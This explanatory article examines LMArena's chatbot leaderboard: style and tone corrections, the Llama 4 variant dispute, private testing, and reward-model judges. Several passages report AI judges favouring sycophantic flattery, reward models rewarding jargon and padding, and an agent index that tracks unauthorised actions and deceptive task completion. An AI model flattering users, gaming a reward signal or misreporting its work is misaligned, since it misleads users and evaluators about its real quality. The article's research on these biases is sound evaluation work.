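Length affects votes about eight times as much as lists do. Leaving length out of the analysis more than triples the estimated effect of lists, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and the estimate then includes some of the effect of length.

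Here is an invented pair of answers, assuming that one standard deviation is 0.5 for every feature.

| Feature | Answer A | Answer B | Relative difference | Standard deviations | Times the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 300 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.249 |
| List items | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Headings | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.048 |
| Bold phrases | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.019 |
| Total | | | | | 0.347 |

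If the two models were equally strong, style alone would give A about 59% of decisive votes, a lead of 60 points on Arena's scale. Suppose all their battles look like this one and A's model wins 60% of them, a lead of 70 points. Style control attributes 60 of those points to presentation, leaving a lead of 10 points, or an expected 51% of decisive votes.

Correcting for style changed the August 2024 ranking. GPT-4o mini fell from sixth to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini are small models, and it may be easier to teach a small model a polished layout than to give it more knowledge.

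### Did a negative tone lose votes?

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the regression. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbots' answers into five tones. "Negative" meant slightly dismissive or mildly critical, and "very negative" meant strongly dismissive, angry or sarcastic.

| Tone of the answer | Pull on votes | Share won against a neutral answer |
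|---|---|---|
| Very negative | −0.003 | 54% |
| Negative | −0.043 | 36% |
| Neutral | −0.026 | – |
| Positive | +0.015 | 59% |
| Very positive | +0.029 | 64% |

A mildly negative tone lost votes. A very negative tone had almost no effect after the adjustment for style. In the unadjusted results, a very negative tone narrowly beat a neutral one but lost to a positive one by about 60% to 40%. Emoji also had almost no effect.

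LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* suggests that very negative answers may do well when users ask for them, as in "Roast me". Its sample answers suggest another explanation. In the "very negative" sample, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot bluntly but correctly replies that it never was and that the question is nonsense. In the "negative" sample, the chatbot quibbles with the wording of a riddle and then wrongly answers that a girl has seven sisters instead of one. If many answers are like these, the tone labels partly measure accuracy, but one sample of each can't show how common the problem is.

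The win rates aren't adjusted for length or for which models wrote the answers. The post also doesn't give the number of battles behind each rate, so the 54% could be due to chance. The pulls look tiny next to the win rates, but if the researchers normalised the tone labels like the other features, a rare tone would have a small pull even if it changed many votes.

Positive answers did well, while Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky found that preferred answers sounded slightly less warm. Both findings can be true because a chatbot can be upbeat without sounding like a friend. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky measured whether an answer's opening sounded like a friend or a stranger, while Gemini rated how cheerful the chatbot was throughout.

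Arena appears to correct its main text ranking for length and formatting by default, but not for tone. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without this correction, called style control. According to its changelog, Arena made the uncorrected version the default for search in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. This implies that the corrected version was already the default for chat. Chen, Chiang and colleagues promised to add the tone correction to every category "soon", but the changelog records no such change between July 2025 and October 2026.

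### Should a ranking remove tone?

The case for correcting tone rests on four premises:

1. A ranking should show which model gives the most useful answers.
2. Tone changes votes even when two answers are equally useful.
3. A developer can change a model's tone without making its answers more useful.
4. A regression can measure the effect of tone separately from everything else.

If all four are true, removing the effect of tone makes the ranking more informative and stops developers from climbing it by changing tone alone. There is good evidence that developers can change tone without improving answers, since the models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained to be warmer made more mistakes. Isley and colleagues' experiment supports the claim about votes, but only weakly for answers that an AI model originally wrote.

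The problem with correcting for style is that tone, clarity and length can themselves make an answer useful. A person who feels attacked may stop reading before the good advice, and someone assembling a bookcase needs numbered steps. A longer answer may also be the only one with a safety warning. So two answers that give the same verdict may not be equally useful.

The invented answers to the letter about the savings show how a correction for length can remove tact. The blunt "leave him" has 15 words and the tactful one 36, with the same reasons, so nearly all the extra words are there to express sympathy. Using words in place of tokens and the same assumed standard deviation of 0.5, the length correction comes to

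(36 − 15) / (36 + 15) / 0.5 × 0.249 = 0.205

or about 36 points. If 55% of voters preferred the tactful answer, this would cancel their entire preference, even if none of them cared about length.

A buyer who wants a model to extract dates from invoices has good reason to use the corrected ranking. A company that answers bereaved customers may find the uncorrected one more relevant, because tact is part of the job. Publishing both, as Arena does, is therefore better than treating either as the true order of quality. But each ranking treats the effects of style on votes as the same for every kind of question, and Arena's experience with search suggests that they vary.

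### What the regression cannot separate

The claim that a regression can isolate tone is the weakest of the four. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and notes, for example, that an answer with step-by-step reasoning may be both longer and better.

Let γ be the true pull of length, δ the pull of some quality that nobody measured, such as thoroughness, and ρ the amount by which thoroughness rises with each unit of length. The regression then estimates the pull of length as roughly

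γ + δ × ρ

This is exact for ordinary linear regression but only approximate for votes. If γ is 0.10, δ is 0.50 and ρ is 0.30, the estimate is 0.25, close to the published figure. A thorough model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its rival's would lose 43 points, although only 17 of them came from length itself and the other 26 came from thoroughness.

Correcting for tone has the same problem. A model that is good at spotting false assumptions will contradict its users more often, so its skill may make it sound more negative. Depending on how voters react to contradiction, the correction could then penalise the model or reward it again for a skill that voters had already credited.

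If a model is equally cheerful in every answer, you can't tell from its votes whether people like the cheerfulness or the content. The leaderboard has to estimate the effect of tone from other models whose tone varies, and voters may react differently to the tone of those models.

Randomly assigning voters to versions of an answer that differ only in tone or length would solve much of this. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials.

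Style control also doesn't detect errors. If a right answer and a wrong one had the same word count and formatting, every z would be zero and the correction would do nothing, whichever one voters preferred. When an answer is long, style control removes some of the advantage it gets from its length, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Arena introduced a factuality feature in July 2026 that ranks models by the accuracy of their answers as well as by human preference, according to its *Product Changelog*.

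### Llama 4 in April 2025

Even a perfectly corrected ranking would mislead people if they couldn't use the model it ranked. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, Arena ranked "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. Meta released a different version for download.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reprinted Arena's response. Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review, added the downloadable version to the site, and promised to tighten its rules.

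The experimental version was among the models that fell when Chen, Chiang and colleagues corrected for style and tone, so its presentation probably won it some votes. But the correction couldn't show that the public had received a different model. Even with style control, a developer who chose Llama 4 for its rank would have been relying on votes for a model other than the one they got.

### The dispute over private testing

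*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which came out the same spring, made a broader complaint. Its researchers were also competing on the leaderboard with their own model, Aya Expanse, which is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. In a passage that Willison quotes, they write that it seemed to appear in fewer battles than companies' closed models. In November 2024 they asked the organisers why, and learned that some companies were privately testing several variants of a model.

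Researchers argued that some companies could test many variants on Arena and publish only the best score, and that developers of closed models received more of the data from battles. Developers could use that data to tune their models to Arena's voters. The researchers also objected that Arena had retired many models without telling their developers, which made the ranking less reliable.

The highest of several variants' scores tends to be too high, even if the variants are equally good. If a company tests ten equally good variants and each score has a 95% interval of ±10 points, the standard error is about 5.1 points. The highest of ten independent scores will then be too high by an average of 1.54 standard errors, or about 8 points, which is slightly more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

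New votes on the released model would remove this kind of luck but not a real difference in appeal. If the ten variants differ in tone and the company releases the most flattering one, that variant will keep its advantage with new voters who like flattery.

Arena disputed the paper's conclusions, but it has changed several rules. It still defends private testing. In its FAQ, Arena argues that companies already try out many versions privately, and that testing them on Arena lets the public influence which ones go forward.

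| Problem raised in 2025 | Arena's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A company can test several variants and publish only the best score | Still allowed, but since September 2025 a score from private testing is "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model |
| The ranked model may differ from the released one | A company that wants an early public score must confirm in writing that the models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ |
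| Some models appear in more battles | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, and Arena weights votes to correct for uneven pairings |
| Some companies get more data | Arena still shares conversations with companies whose unreleased models it tests |
| Models disappear without notice | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

In its policy, Arena states that this weighting keeps scores "unbiased" no matter how it chooses the pairings. Even if that is true, models can still be treated unequally. A model with a quarter as many battles has a confidence interval about twice as wide, and its developer still gets less data.

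Disclosure and training are still in dispute. The policy doesn't require companies to publish how many variants they tested or how the rejected ones scored, so outsiders can't calculate how much selection raised a score. People also disagree about whether training on Arena's conversations makes a model more useful or only better at winning on Arena. Both effects could occur at once, and votes on Arena can't separate them. A test would have to use tasks from outside Arena to compare models trained with and without its conversations.

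### Arena's customers and its newer rankings

Arena also earns money from companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025, it launched a paid evaluation service for businesses, developers and AI labs. It has raised $150 million from investors led by Felicis and the University of California's investment arm. Arena later announced that its annualised revenue, which is recent income projected over a full year, had reached $100 million within eight months.

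This is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't show that customers get better scores. Arena has published its ranking software, so outsiders can check the method on the votes it releases, but they can't reproduce the full ranking because Arena releases only part of its data.

Some of Arena's newer rankings rely less on what voters like. On 8 October 2026 it introduced an Alignment Index for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as editing files or searching the web. Arena builds the index from real user sessions with agents and looks for three kinds of failure: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. A pleasant manner should help an agent less here than in a vote, since the index is about what the agent did. But the index doesn't test whether a chatbot gives good advice about a marriage.

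### When a model replaces the voters

In July 2026, Arena also launched AutoEvals, which rank models without having people vote on each comparison. They use reward models, which are AI models trained on millions of users' preferences to predict which answers people would prefer. Using reward models is much faster and cheaper than collecting votes, and developers use the same kind of model to train chatbots.

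*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models' preferences match people's on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, an AI model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate it, then rewrote them again without it. Because both versions were rewrites, any general effect of rewriting would apply to both.

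One question was about the health benefits of exercise. A plain answer said that research shows exercise has several benefits. The sycophantic version began, "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and praised the "insightful question".

Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The researchers then compared that preference with the choices of four reward models and three general AI models acting as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

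The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness, which the reward models chose much more often than people did. It was lowest for lists, at about 15%, because people and the reward models both tended to choose answers with lists. For sycophancy, people chose the flattering answer about 50% of the time and the reward models did so about as often, but the AI judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

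Some of this disagreement comes from using only three voters. If 60% of the public prefers one answer, a majority of three will choose it only about 65% of the time. A judge that always picked the public's favorite would disagree with such panels on about 35% of pairs. But small panels can't explain why the models erred consistently in one direction. Across the five features, exaggerating a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

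The human judges were also onlookers rather than askers. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, askers favoured a chatbot that agreed with them, so an AI judge's preference for flattery might be closer to theirs. That would make it better at predicting askers' votes, but not at judging advice.

A reward model can strengthen a bias because its training data records which answer won but not why. If detailed answers tend to win and tend to be long, the model may learn to reward length, even when the extra words are padding. The same confusion between detail and length limits style control, but here it becomes part of the model that scores the answers.

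A reward model can also turn a slight preference into an absolute one. In the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. A model that learned only this preference and always picked the likelier winner would choose the answer with jargon in every such pair. A ranking that averaged the model's predicted probabilities, instead of counting its picks, would keep the figure at 54.4%.

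People also have different biases, some of which cancel out in a crowd. A single reward model applies the same biases to every comparison, so running it a million times gives a very precise estimate of that model's preferences. If a developer trains a chatbot to score well with that model, the training rewards adding jargon to every answer. Another reward model trained on similar votes might also rate those answers highly and fail to detect the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found that AI judges' preferences did not track more concrete measures of alignment.

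Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with new training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added it to the answer people had rejected, and trained the models to still score the other answer higher. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not overvalued either feature before, so the training made them undervalue both.
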